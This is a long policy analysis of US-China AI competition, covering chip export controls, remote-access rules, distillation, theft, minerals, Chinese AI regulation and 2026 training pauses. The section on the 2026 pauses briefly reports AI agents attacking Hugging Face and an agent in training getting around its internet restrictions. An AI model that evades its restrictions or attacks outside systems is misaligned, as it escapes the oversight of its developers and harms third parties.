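| October 2023 | Introduced performance density, and restricted more tools and more countries | Rent chips abroad or smuggle them |
| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | Keep renting and smuggling |
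| January to May 2025 | Issued a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, then declined to enforce it | Keep renting and smuggling |
| January 2026 | Began to review H200 sales case by case | Buy H200s with a licence |
| November 2026 | Required licences to supply overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies | Rent small amounts freely, or larger amounts if BIS agrees |

### Selling the H200

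Nvidia's H200 is a faster version of its H100, and the company has since released better chips. President Trump approved sales of the H200 to China in December 2025. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. According to the Federal Register (2026), sales of a chip to China can't exceed half of its sales to American users, an independent laboratory must test every shipment, and the buyer must keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely.

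According to a congressional committee's summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, the Commerce Department showed Nvidia its proposals for these conditions, and Nvidia relayed edits from Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, notes that it is not known whether the department adopted any of the edits.

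The same committee revealed that between December 2025 and May 2026 the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies. If all were H200s in one data centre, they could do a training run of 10²⁷ calculations in about a month. But approval doesn't mean the chips were sold, and Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s. His claim helps the administration, which is under attack for allowing the sales, but it is also consistent with Beijing's long campaign to get companies to buy Chinese chips.

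Some of the chips evidently reached buyers the US government didn't want to have them. Reuters found that a university with deep ties to the Chinese military bought H200s in October 2026, although it was on a US blacklist.

### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule on chips that Chinese companies use without owning. Under one of its two main parts, companies now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Under the other, they need a licence for any shipment of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company.

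"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts this at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, while The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate of 750 H100s or H200s. Both are right because they refer to different chips. An H100 or H200 scores about 15,800 TPP, so it takes about 760 to reach the threshold. Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000, so it takes about 333. A developer with 750 H100s would need more than a century for a run of 10²⁷ calculations. Spreading the work over a network of smaller sites wouldn't avoid the limit, because the rule treats linked data centres as one, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

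The Institute for Progress had estimated that China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, and another 7 per cent from smuggling, according to *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. If the United States stopped both entirely, China would have about 60 per cent of the compute it otherwise would. This would add a little over two months to the American lead, based on the earlier calculation that halving Chinese compute adds about three months. If halving it adds only two months, as past experience suggests, the gain would be about six weeks.

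The real effect will probably be smaller. BIS will review applications case by case, so it could let much of the renting continue. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, and officials may struggle to tell whether a distant chip is running a recommendation system or training a model. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

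The rule is also open to legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its rules, and that it had supported a bill to extend its authority. That support suggests BIS thought it needed the bill, which the House of Representatives passed in January. BIS now maintains that renting computing power to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, a claim National Law Review's lawyers openly disbelieve.

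### Have the controls slowed China down?

Chinese developers say they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Justin Lin, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of the company's computing power, leaving little for research. The companies' behaviour supports these complaints, even though complaining could also be a way to get help from Beijing. The chip analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that by January 2025 ByteDance was already a leading customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services. Companies wouldn't go abroad for so much of their compute if they could get enough at home.

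It is harder to say how much of the shortage comes from the controls. The largest American companies each plan to spend about nine times as much a year as Alibaba does. If Chinese companies could buy the same chips at the same prices with their present budgets, the United States might still have around nine times as much compute. That is within the range of estimates for the actual ratio, so the difference in spending could account for almost all of the gap. This comparison understates the effect of the controls, because Chinese companies plan their spending around the chips they can get and would probably spend more if the best ones were on sale. Still, it suggests that lifting the controls wouldn't bring China level with the United States.

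China's own chips don't yet fill the gap. Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* reports that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, could process about 1.12 million wafers a month at the end of September, up 10 per cent in a year. (A wafer is the silicon disc from which a factory cuts chips, and SMIC counts in eight-inch equivalents.) Most of these wafers become ordinary chips for phones, cars and appliances, so the total is a poor guide to how many AI chips China can make. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's AI chips would provide about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Huawei would make more chips, but Nvidia's output would grow faster. McGuire supports strict controls, and a forecast of this kind depends heavily on how many of SMIC's chips work.

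Bessent says China is "probably many years behind" on quality, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Chen Jing, a Chinese technology analyst quoted in Global Times, says chips from Huawei and Cambricon can already do much of the work of running finished models. Both could be right, because training a new model requires thousands of chips to work together for months, which is much harder than using a finished model to answer a customer's question.

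The controls also pushed Chinese engineers to use chips more efficiently. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in the equivalent of about 57 days, and arranged the calculations to reduce the effect of the slower links between chips. This took a small fraction of the computing that comparable American models were thought to have needed. But DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could use them on far more chips. An efficiency gain permanently narrows the gap only if it stays secret or helps a country with few chips more than one with many.

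The lag has stayed roughly steady since 2023. The controls may have stopped China from catching up, or they may have made little difference. Chips last for years, and Chinese companies had bought many before the rules tightened, so any effect would appear late. CNBC now expects tighter access to chips and limits on distillation to widen the gap through 2027, according to Global Times. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms analyst, told the newspaper that the gap "could persist for quite some time", which is a striking thing for a state-backed newspaper to print. He still thinks China could do better at making AI cheap and practical.

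### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Jensen Huang of Nvidia has long argued that the export controls give Huawei a protected market. Before 2022, Alibaba and Tencent had little reason to buy Chinese AI chips because Nvidia's were better and came with mature software. Now they have a reason, and their purchases and feedback help Huawei improve. Huang would gain from more sales to China, but the controls do help Huawei in this way.

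Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing wanted to make its own chips anyway. It set up its first national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the main controls. The scarce H200 orders give this argument some support, since China still favoured its own chips when Washington offered a better one. But by then Chinese buyers had learned from three years of restrictions that American supply could stop at any time, and they might have ordered more in 2022.

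Three kinds of evidence would help to separate the two views:

- **Growth in computing power.** The number of wafers or chips matters less than what they can calculate in total. If American hardware grows fivefold a year, as in the earlier calculation, Chinese production must grow faster than that to narrow the gap.
- **Differences between tools.** If the controls mainly stimulate Chinese industry, Chinese toolmakers should advance fastest where foreign machines are hardest to get. So far the pattern looks more like the opposite. The Chinese company NAURA sells machines for etching chips and depositing materials on them, while Xiang names the most advanced lithography machines, which ASML has never been allowed to ship to China, as the remaining bottleneck. But lithography is also the hardest technology to copy.
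- **Choices without pressure.** If Chinese companies could buy either kind of chip and Beijing didn't lean on them, their orders would show whether Huawei had really caught up or was living off a captive market.

The controls probably widen the gap in the next few years, because Chinese factories cannot soon replace the chips that the controls block. It is much less certain whether the controls will narrow the gap in the 2030s. The case for them is therefore stronger if automated research makes the next few years decisive than if the contest lasts decades.

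The limits on China also depend on other countries. The 2023 rules on chip-making tools partly followed Dutch and Japanese restrictions, and if either government relaxed its restrictions, Washington would have to coerce an ally or accept that some tools would reach China.

### Copying American models

Distillation, or training on another model's answers, lets a developer skip some of the computing it would otherwise need. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

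The evidence comes from the records of Anthropic, which competes with all three companies and wants tighter chip controls. Anthropic can count the exchanges, but it has to infer who was behind the accounts. It is well placed to do so because it sees payment details, internet addresses and patterns of questions. Nobody outside the three companies knows how much the exchanges improved their models.

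Distillation could be helping China a lot. In 2025 DeepSeek taught much smaller models to reason using about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its R1 model. Anthropic's count of exchanges is 20 times as large, although many of them may have been useless. But a model trained to imitate another has difficulty overtaking it, and its developer still needs chips to train and run it. Distillation therefore helps explain how China stays only a few months behind with so little compute, but not how it could pull ahead.

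American companies control most of the defenses against distillation. They can check who their customers are, look for thousands of accounts asking similar questions, hide a model's reasoning and warn one another about suspicious users. These measures annoy honest customers, and determined copiers will open new accounts. An American developer that releases an open-weight model gives up these defenses for that model. Chinese distillation therefore changes the lead, but by how much depends a good deal on American decisions.

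### Stolen secrets

The best-documented theft involves Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while working with Chinese technology companies. An American jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The case doesn't show that a Chinese company used the files to build anything better.

The spying allegations around Nvidia are less settled. Alice Huang, the woman in the Jensen Huang affair, is a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. American authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed smuggled chips to China, and the company denies wrongdoing. No public evidence shows that she obtained Nvidia's designs, so for now the affair is more relevant to smuggling than to technology theft.

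Stealing a frontier model's weights would matter more than any other theft. Distillation takes months and passes on some abilities, whereas stolen weights would give the thief the whole model in a day. The lag would then disappear until the Americans built a better model, though the thief would still need chips to run the stolen one for many users.

Better security at American laboratories is the main protection against theft, and it doesn't need Beijing's consent. It slows research, though, because engineers work faster when they can all see everything. Negotiation is unlikely to help much. *US-China AI rivalry, part 1* (Li, 2026) listed theft of intellectual property among the subjects for the September talks, but neither government's account of the AI agreement mentions it.

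### Minerals

China's large share of the production of some minerals gives it leverage that the United States can't counter with better laboratories. In December 2024, after the Biden administration widened its chip controls, China banned exports to the United States of several minerals used in chips and military equipment, including gallium, germanium and antimony. China produced 99 per cent of the world's raw gallium in 2025, about 80 per cent of its natural graphite and 36 per cent of its mined antimony, according to American government estimates cited by The Straits Times.

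China also dominates rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. When Washington extended its blacklist to companies' subsidiaries in September 2025, Beijing responded with much broader rare-earth controls. Both governments suspended their measures under the truce that followed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the American suspension until 10 January 2027. This is the clearest documented case of a Chinese action limiting an American control. It kept open a route by which Chinese companies can get technology, though it didn't make any Chinese model better.

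Reducing this dependence is partly within American control but slow. The United States and its allies can open mines and refineries and recover gallium as a by-product of aluminium production. Chinese producers can undercut them, though, so governments may have to guarantee a price for years. At a summit in Manila in November, Trump promoted deals with India, Australia and Japan to rely less on "any single foreign supplier". Until those deals yield supplies, each time Washington tightens chip controls it has to consider what Beijing might stop selling.

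### Competition for other countries

Chinese companies can also weaken the American position by offering good models at low prices. Their lead in downloads and their popularity with American firms such as Airbnb are well documented. It is less certain that this will make other countries dependent on Beijing, because a company that downloads an open-weight model can keep it whatever Beijing does and can replace it when a better one appears.

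Hardware would be harder to replace, and open models could help sell it. DeepSeek has released the weights of V4 Pro, and a free software project already supports the model on several Huawei chips. A data centre in Malaysia could buy the chips and the model as a package. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world "risks violating" American rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The warning may deter companies that do business in the United States, but it doesn't provide other companies with a better alternative.

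The November rule makes this competition harder for American chipmakers. A Malaysian or Brazilian company now needs a licence to import chips that an American company in the same country can import without one. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says that chip designers based in Israel also face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. Washington has reason to be cautious, since it suspects diversion in these five countries. But it is also asking them to build on American technology, and the rule has shown them how quickly the terms can change.

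Foreign users learned a similar lesson in June 2026, when foreign nationals briefly lost access to Anthropic models. There is no good measure of how many customers left as a result. But a hospital abroad that relies on a closed American model has to allow for the chance that the model will stop working for political reasons, a risk it can avoid with an open-weight model. Americans can reduce this Chinese advantage more easily than any other, by making access more predictable and releasing better open models.

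### Do tighter controls stop the safety talks?

So far, the limits on China haven't stopped diplomacy between the two countries. China's Commerce Ministry said the November rule contradicted understandings between the two presidents, and The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, a Bloomberg report, suggested that the dispute might affect the AI talks. Yet the Shenzhen summit went ahead, and on 24 November Beijing extended its pause on the mineral ban, although it could have retaliated just by letting the pause expire.

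Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese Commerce Ministry, gave a generous explanation for this patience, saying that American agencies have "different practices". But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent runs the Treasury, so the official in charge of the AI dialogue was also behind the new controls. Beijing must know this and has chosen to keep talking to him.

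China has its own reasons to keep relations calm. Xi faces a Communist Party congress in 2027 and wants stability before then. China also benefited in November when Trump persuaded Nvidia to bring back Jensen Huang, who defends chip sales to China, as chief executive. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University in Shanghai says Beijing is keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce but "retains a re-escalation switch" in case Washington goes further.

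The United States may well tighten its controls further. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, has said it will do so if it confirms that some of the most advanced chips reached China, and the Republican congressman Michael McCaul expects both parties to support new legislation. The tariff truce, China's pauses on minerals and rare earths, and the American suspension of the subsidiary rule all expire on 10 January. If the AI dialogue survives a breakdown of that truce, that will be much stronger evidence that the two governments can separate AI safety from their competition over chips.

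The contest already affects what the talks could achieve. A verified limit on training would require each side to reveal how many chips it has, which an incident channel would not, and the controls give Chinese companies a reason to hide theirs. A company with smuggled chips can't declare them without admitting how it got them. The November rule could help a little, because it requires operators of data centres outside China to find out who is using large amounts of their computing power, and inspectors would need the same records.

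## Would safety rules at home cost the United States its lead?

Most of the safety measures under discussion in Washington would probably shorten the United States' lead by a month or less. Rules that slowed research year after year would be more dangerous because the delays would add up. Opponents of regulation rarely distinguish between these two kinds of rules, and they often claim falsely that China has no AI safety rules.

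### China as a reason not to regulate

Long before ChatGPT, American technology companies were arguing that regulation would help China get ahead. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers test their most powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", and the governor vetoed the bill. Transformer discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic, which wants stricter rules than Andreessen Horowitz does.

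In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That November Trump called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", and warned that otherwise China could "easily catch" up, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US*. A month later he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Companies would find one set of rules cheaper to follow than 50, which is a reason for Congress to pass a federal law. Until it does, striking down state laws would leave frontier developers with hardly any binding rules.

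Trump has changed his mind several times since. In spring 2026, after the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed Washington, he told Fox News that "there should be regulations on AI" (Connecticut Public, 2026). In May he was about to sign an order inviting companies to let the government test new models 90 days before release. He cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, saying he didn't want anything to "get in the way of that lead". On 2 June he signed a version that cut the 90 days to 30, according to *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026).

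Trump returned to the subject on 8 November, five days after his party lost both houses of Congress, in an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat for CBS News (*60 Minutes Transcript*, 2026). He said he didn't "mind guardrails" but wouldn't accept rules that put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). He added, "And China has no guardrails, by the way" (Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*).

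Douthat replied that Beijing had the guardrails of a totalitarian state. According to Lautier, in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*, Trump answered that whatever Xi says there is law. That answer nearly concedes the point, since a government that can stop any company overnight has a very strong guardrail if it chooses to use it. Trump also said that the Justice Department could manage the risk, and that he had told the head of one large AI company to prepare for prison. Prosecution doesn't delay the release of AI systems, but it comes after the damage, and executives can't tell in advance which precautions would keep them out of jail.

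### How a rule could shrink the lead

Rules can make a country lose its lead because companies spend money and staff time on complying, they wait for approval, and investors or researchers may leave for somewhere less strict. Vice President Vance made the strongest version of this claim in Paris in February 2025, when he said excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry", as Internet Governance Project (2025) reports.

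The fear that safety rules will drive away people and money is hard to apply to China, because an American company that moved there would face more such rules. People and money could still go to Singapore or the Gulf, or leave AI altogether. Small companies are also more vulnerable than large ones because they have fewer customers over whom to spread legal costs. California's later law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

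The other two effects of safety rules can be measured as lost time, again assuming that each country's effective compute grows 15-fold a year. If American developers have to give a share *c* of their compute to safety work, they fall behind by −ln(1 − *c*) / ln 15 years, or about a week if the share is 5 per cent.

| What the rule does | Cost to the American lead |
|---|---|
| Takes 5 per cent of compute for safety work | About 1 week, once |
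| Stops all frontier training for two weeks | About 2 weeks, once |
| Holds every new model for 30 days before release | About 1 month in the models on sale, once |
| Slows progress by 5 per cent | About 18 days, every year |

The 30-day wait takes a month off the lead only once, because every model arrives 30 days late and the time between models stays the same. This assumes that developers can work on the next model while they wait. The slowdown in the last row starts small, but its effect grows every year. A 5 per cent slowdown would use up a six-month lead in ten years, and a 20 per cent slowdown would do it in two and a half. A rule that made companies seek approval for every large experiment could slow development in this way, but a test before release probably wouldn't.

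### What China requires

Sheehan writes that China has had the world's most burdensome AI rules for the past four years, with more than half a dozen binding national regulations. The most important, from 2023, requires companies that offer generative AI to the public to register their models and test them before release. They must ask each model thousands of questions on sensitive subjects such as "incitement to subvert state power", and it must answer at least 90 per cent "correctly". Companies must screen their training data in a similar way. Under a technical standard from 2024, a model may also refuse no more than 5 per cent of a set of harmless questions, so developers can't pass by making it refuse everything.

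Later rules go beyond censorship. Since September 2025, services have had to label AI-generated content with a notice that people can see or hear and a marker in the file's data. Rules for companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, took effect in July 2026. A December 2025 draft would have required these chatbots to remind users to take a break after two hours.

China's rules already went further than Biden's AI order when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Biden's order mainly required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and test results to the government, while China required a model to pass a test before the public could use it. This history undermines the argument that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, made that month. He said R1 showed Trump was right to rescind Biden's order, which he said had "hamstrung" American companies "without asking whether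 China would do the same".

However, China's 2023 regulation doesn't apply to models that a company keeps away from the Chinese public, so developers can train what they like in the laboratory. The required tests are also mostly about politics. China's experience is therefore useful evidence about rules on release, but it provides little evidence of how much a limit on training would slow AI development.

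### Did the rules slow Chinese companies?

China's generative AI regulation did slow some companies at first. According to Sheehan, some waited several months for permission, and others looked at the requirements and moved from generative AI to industrial uses. American opponents of regulation predict the same kinds of delays and departures. The longest Chinese lag that Epoch AI measured, 14 months, also came in May 2024, nine months after the regulation took effect. But the regulation may not explain all of that lag, because GPT-4, the model that Chinese developers were chasing, was already five months old when the regulation began, and the United States tightened its chip controls soon afterwards.

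Sheehan puts more weight on what happened next, when companies such as DeepSeek began to release models that competed with American ones. He says China "largely caught up", which is generous, since its lag in early 2026 was about the same as its average since 2023. His narrower claim in the July article on safety in parallel, that the rules "didn't dramatically slow down innovation", is easier to defend.

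He thinks Beijing's approach to regulation helped. The government issues narrow rules on single problems, revises them often, and leaves many details to technical standards that companies help write. In 2022 the regulators had only a crude understanding of algorithms. They learned more over years of meetings with companies, and enforcement became quicker and more reasonable.

Still, growth after regulation doesn't show that regulation was harmless, because nobody can observe how China would have done without the rules. If they slowed Chinese progress by 10 per cent over the three years from August 2023, they set China back 3.6 months. Without them, China's lag behind the United States might now be about three months instead of six or seven. The published measurements are as consistent with that possibility as with Sheehan's account. He warns that policy matters far less than capital, talent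 and computing power, so the effects of those larger forces could easily hide a moderate slowdown.

*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle in which the Chinese government moves between control and growth depending on how advanced it thinks China is. If officials relax the rules when companies fall behind, the rules will appear to hold companies back less than they would have if officials had kept them strict. Rules may also slow a follower less than a leader. A Chinese company waiting for approval could study the latest American models, but a company at the frontier has nobody ahead of it to copy.

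China's experience shows that binding rules don't have to ruin an AI industry, but it doesn't show how much similar rules would set back the United States.

### The pauses of 2026

American companies paused some of their AI training in 2026, although no law required it. On 18 August, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

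OpenAI paused work again in September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. This pause covered training, testing and the use of tools for its most capable models. The company said it would resume training only once it was confident in its new safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to the Wall Street Journal.

Epoch AI puts the lag for open-weight models at four months, and OpenAI's two-week pause in August equaled about one ninth of that. The pause was between one eleventh and one seventeenth of a Chinese lag of five to eight months. In the CBS interview, Trump put China about a year behind, according to Arab 48, an Arabic-language news site, and the pause was one twenty-sixth of a year. If Trump believes the lead is that large, he has less reason to fear a short pause.

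Even the right fraction can overstate the loss. The American lead depends on whichever American company is ahead, so a pause at one company may not reduce it at all. OpenAI stopped only part of its work, and its engineers could work on other things in the meantime. Chinese developers who learn from American releases might also have had to wait longer for the next one.

The fraction can also be too small. Restarting a large training run may take longer than the pause, and repeated pauses add up, so nine two-week pauses would use up a four-month lead. A delay would also matter more if AI began to automate research. If research output were doubling every month, a two-week delay would leave a company with about 30 percent less output than it would otherwise have had.

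The arithmetic also leaves out any accident that the pause prevents. Suppose a serious accident would force a laboratory to close for 26 weeks. A two-week pause then saves more time than it takes, on average, if it lowers the chance of that accident by more than 2/26, or about 8 percentage points. Few precautions will have such a large effect, but this calculation counts only time, not the people an accident might hurt.

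In late November American models were still well ahead on the Artificial Analysis index. This is weak evidence that the pauses did no harm, because nobody knows how far ahead those models would have been without them. China's growth is weak evidence about its rules for the same reason.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed a one-page safety accord. Each company promised controls to monitor models for dangerous abilities and stop them from breaking into other systems, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee all this. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, and it sets no common auditor or testing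 method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

- **By 31 December 2026,** they will form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will introduce the controls.
- **By 31 January 2027,** they will have minimum standards for the controls in place, and "will aim to" have the board committee meet.

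The companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to TNOnline's *EUA*. Government testers are not involved. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the accord with the June order, which at least set up a voluntary way for the government to examine models before release.

None of these steps delays a model unless someone finds a problem with it. The direct cost is a few salaries and an auditor's fees, which is little for companies spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres. Six competitors signed, so they evidently don't think audits and internal controls threaten their position, though they may have signed because they can ignore the accord when it becomes expensive.

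The accord's first serious test will come when an auditor finds a fault in a model a week before launch. A company that delays the launch could lose customers to one that doesn't. A law binding every American developer would remove the fear of losing customers to American rivals, but not to Chinese ones. The signatories wrote that it could eventually be sensible to turn their four promises into law, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

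### The dispute over pacing

Some people in the industry want more than audits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei argued for pacing, or holding back the most advanced AI so that safety work can keep up. He wanted outside evaluators and coordination between companies first, then international cooperation. Anthropic committed to using outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

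The employees of frontier companies who wrote to Washington in July asked only for the capacity to pace automated research. Building that capacity needn't slow anything today, so it would do little to reduce the US lead. The coordination between companies that Amodei proposes would slow them sooner, and it might need new legislation, because competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law.

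Trump dismissed the push for AI regulation, saying that all the country needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). He also argued that winning the race would itself help with the risks, as ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports. He has a point, because the country in front meets new dangers first and may have time to deal with them before its rival catches up. But the lead makes people safer only if Washington uses that time, which it can't do if it rejects every precaution for fear of shortening the lead.

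Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, attacks Anthropic's motives in The Daily Wire's *The High-Stakes AI Race Between The World’s Global Superpowers*. He says an Anthropic policy paper proposes that the United States build a strong safety regime at home and then negotiate with China from that position. He calls this a plan for a "regulatory thicket" that only Anthropic could navigate. He also says the company treats intelligence as the decisive front in the contest because it sells the most intelligent models, and that it wants to restrict open models, which compete with its own.

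Leamer is right that heavy rules can protect large companies. Anthropic could easily afford a $10 million compliance programme that would put most start-ups out of business. But his own side has interests too. Build American AI is an offshoot of Leading the Future, a political fund that OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched. The fund has raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. Since both sides stand to gain, their motives don't show whether the rules are worth having.

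His best argument is that most businesses don't need the best model, and that one with 80 per cent of the ability at 20 per cent of the cost will win far more of the market. This is a good reason not to burden cheap open models, but it weakens the case against rules for frontier models. If few customers need the very best model, a month's delay in supplying it won't lose many of them.

According to Leamer, Anthropic puts rules at home before talks with Beijing. This order helps American officials, who can hardly ask China to require tests that are voluntary in the United States. But if Washington has already bound its own companies, Beijing gets some of the benefit without giving anything in return. Congress could reduce this problem by passing the less burdensome precautions immediately and having the more burdensome ones take effect only when China adopts something similar.

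### Can one country slow down alone?

The United States can slow down for a while without losing its lead. If it slows its progress by a share *f* while China continues at full speed, a lead of *L* months lasts *L*/*f* months. A six-month lead would last one year if the United States moved at half speed, and five years if it moved at nine tenths of full speed. China would also slow somewhat if its developers depend on American advances. If half of the American slowdown passed through to them, the lead would last twice as long, but this effect would end once China caught up and had nothing left to copy.

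China might not try to overtake the United States during an American slowdown. Its main plan for spreading AI through its economy doesn't mention human-level AI or superintelligence, and the government hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one project, as Transformer points out. But the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have said that they want to build human-level AI, and a slowdown could tempt Beijing to back them. In Washington, the companies' case for speeding up again would get stronger as the gap closed. A slowdown that lasted longer than the American lead would therefore require China to slow down too, and each country would need some way to check that the other was doing so.

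The way Americans talk about the race makes it harder to argue for safety rules in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for Chinese advocates of safety guardrails. Officials in each country can cite the other's haste as a reason not to regulate.

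Many useful rules don't depend on what China does, and securing model weights against theft even protects the lead. Sheehan adds that rules letting outsiders verify companies' claims could increase public confidence and adoption.

Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations describes a "trilemma" for American policymakers, who want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation going, though these goals can conflict. Neglecting the public can also shrink the country's lead, since local opposition to data centres, as in Texas, could reduce it by about as much as a two-week halt to all frontier training. But safety rules alone wouldn't win over these opponents, who object mainly to living near data centres.
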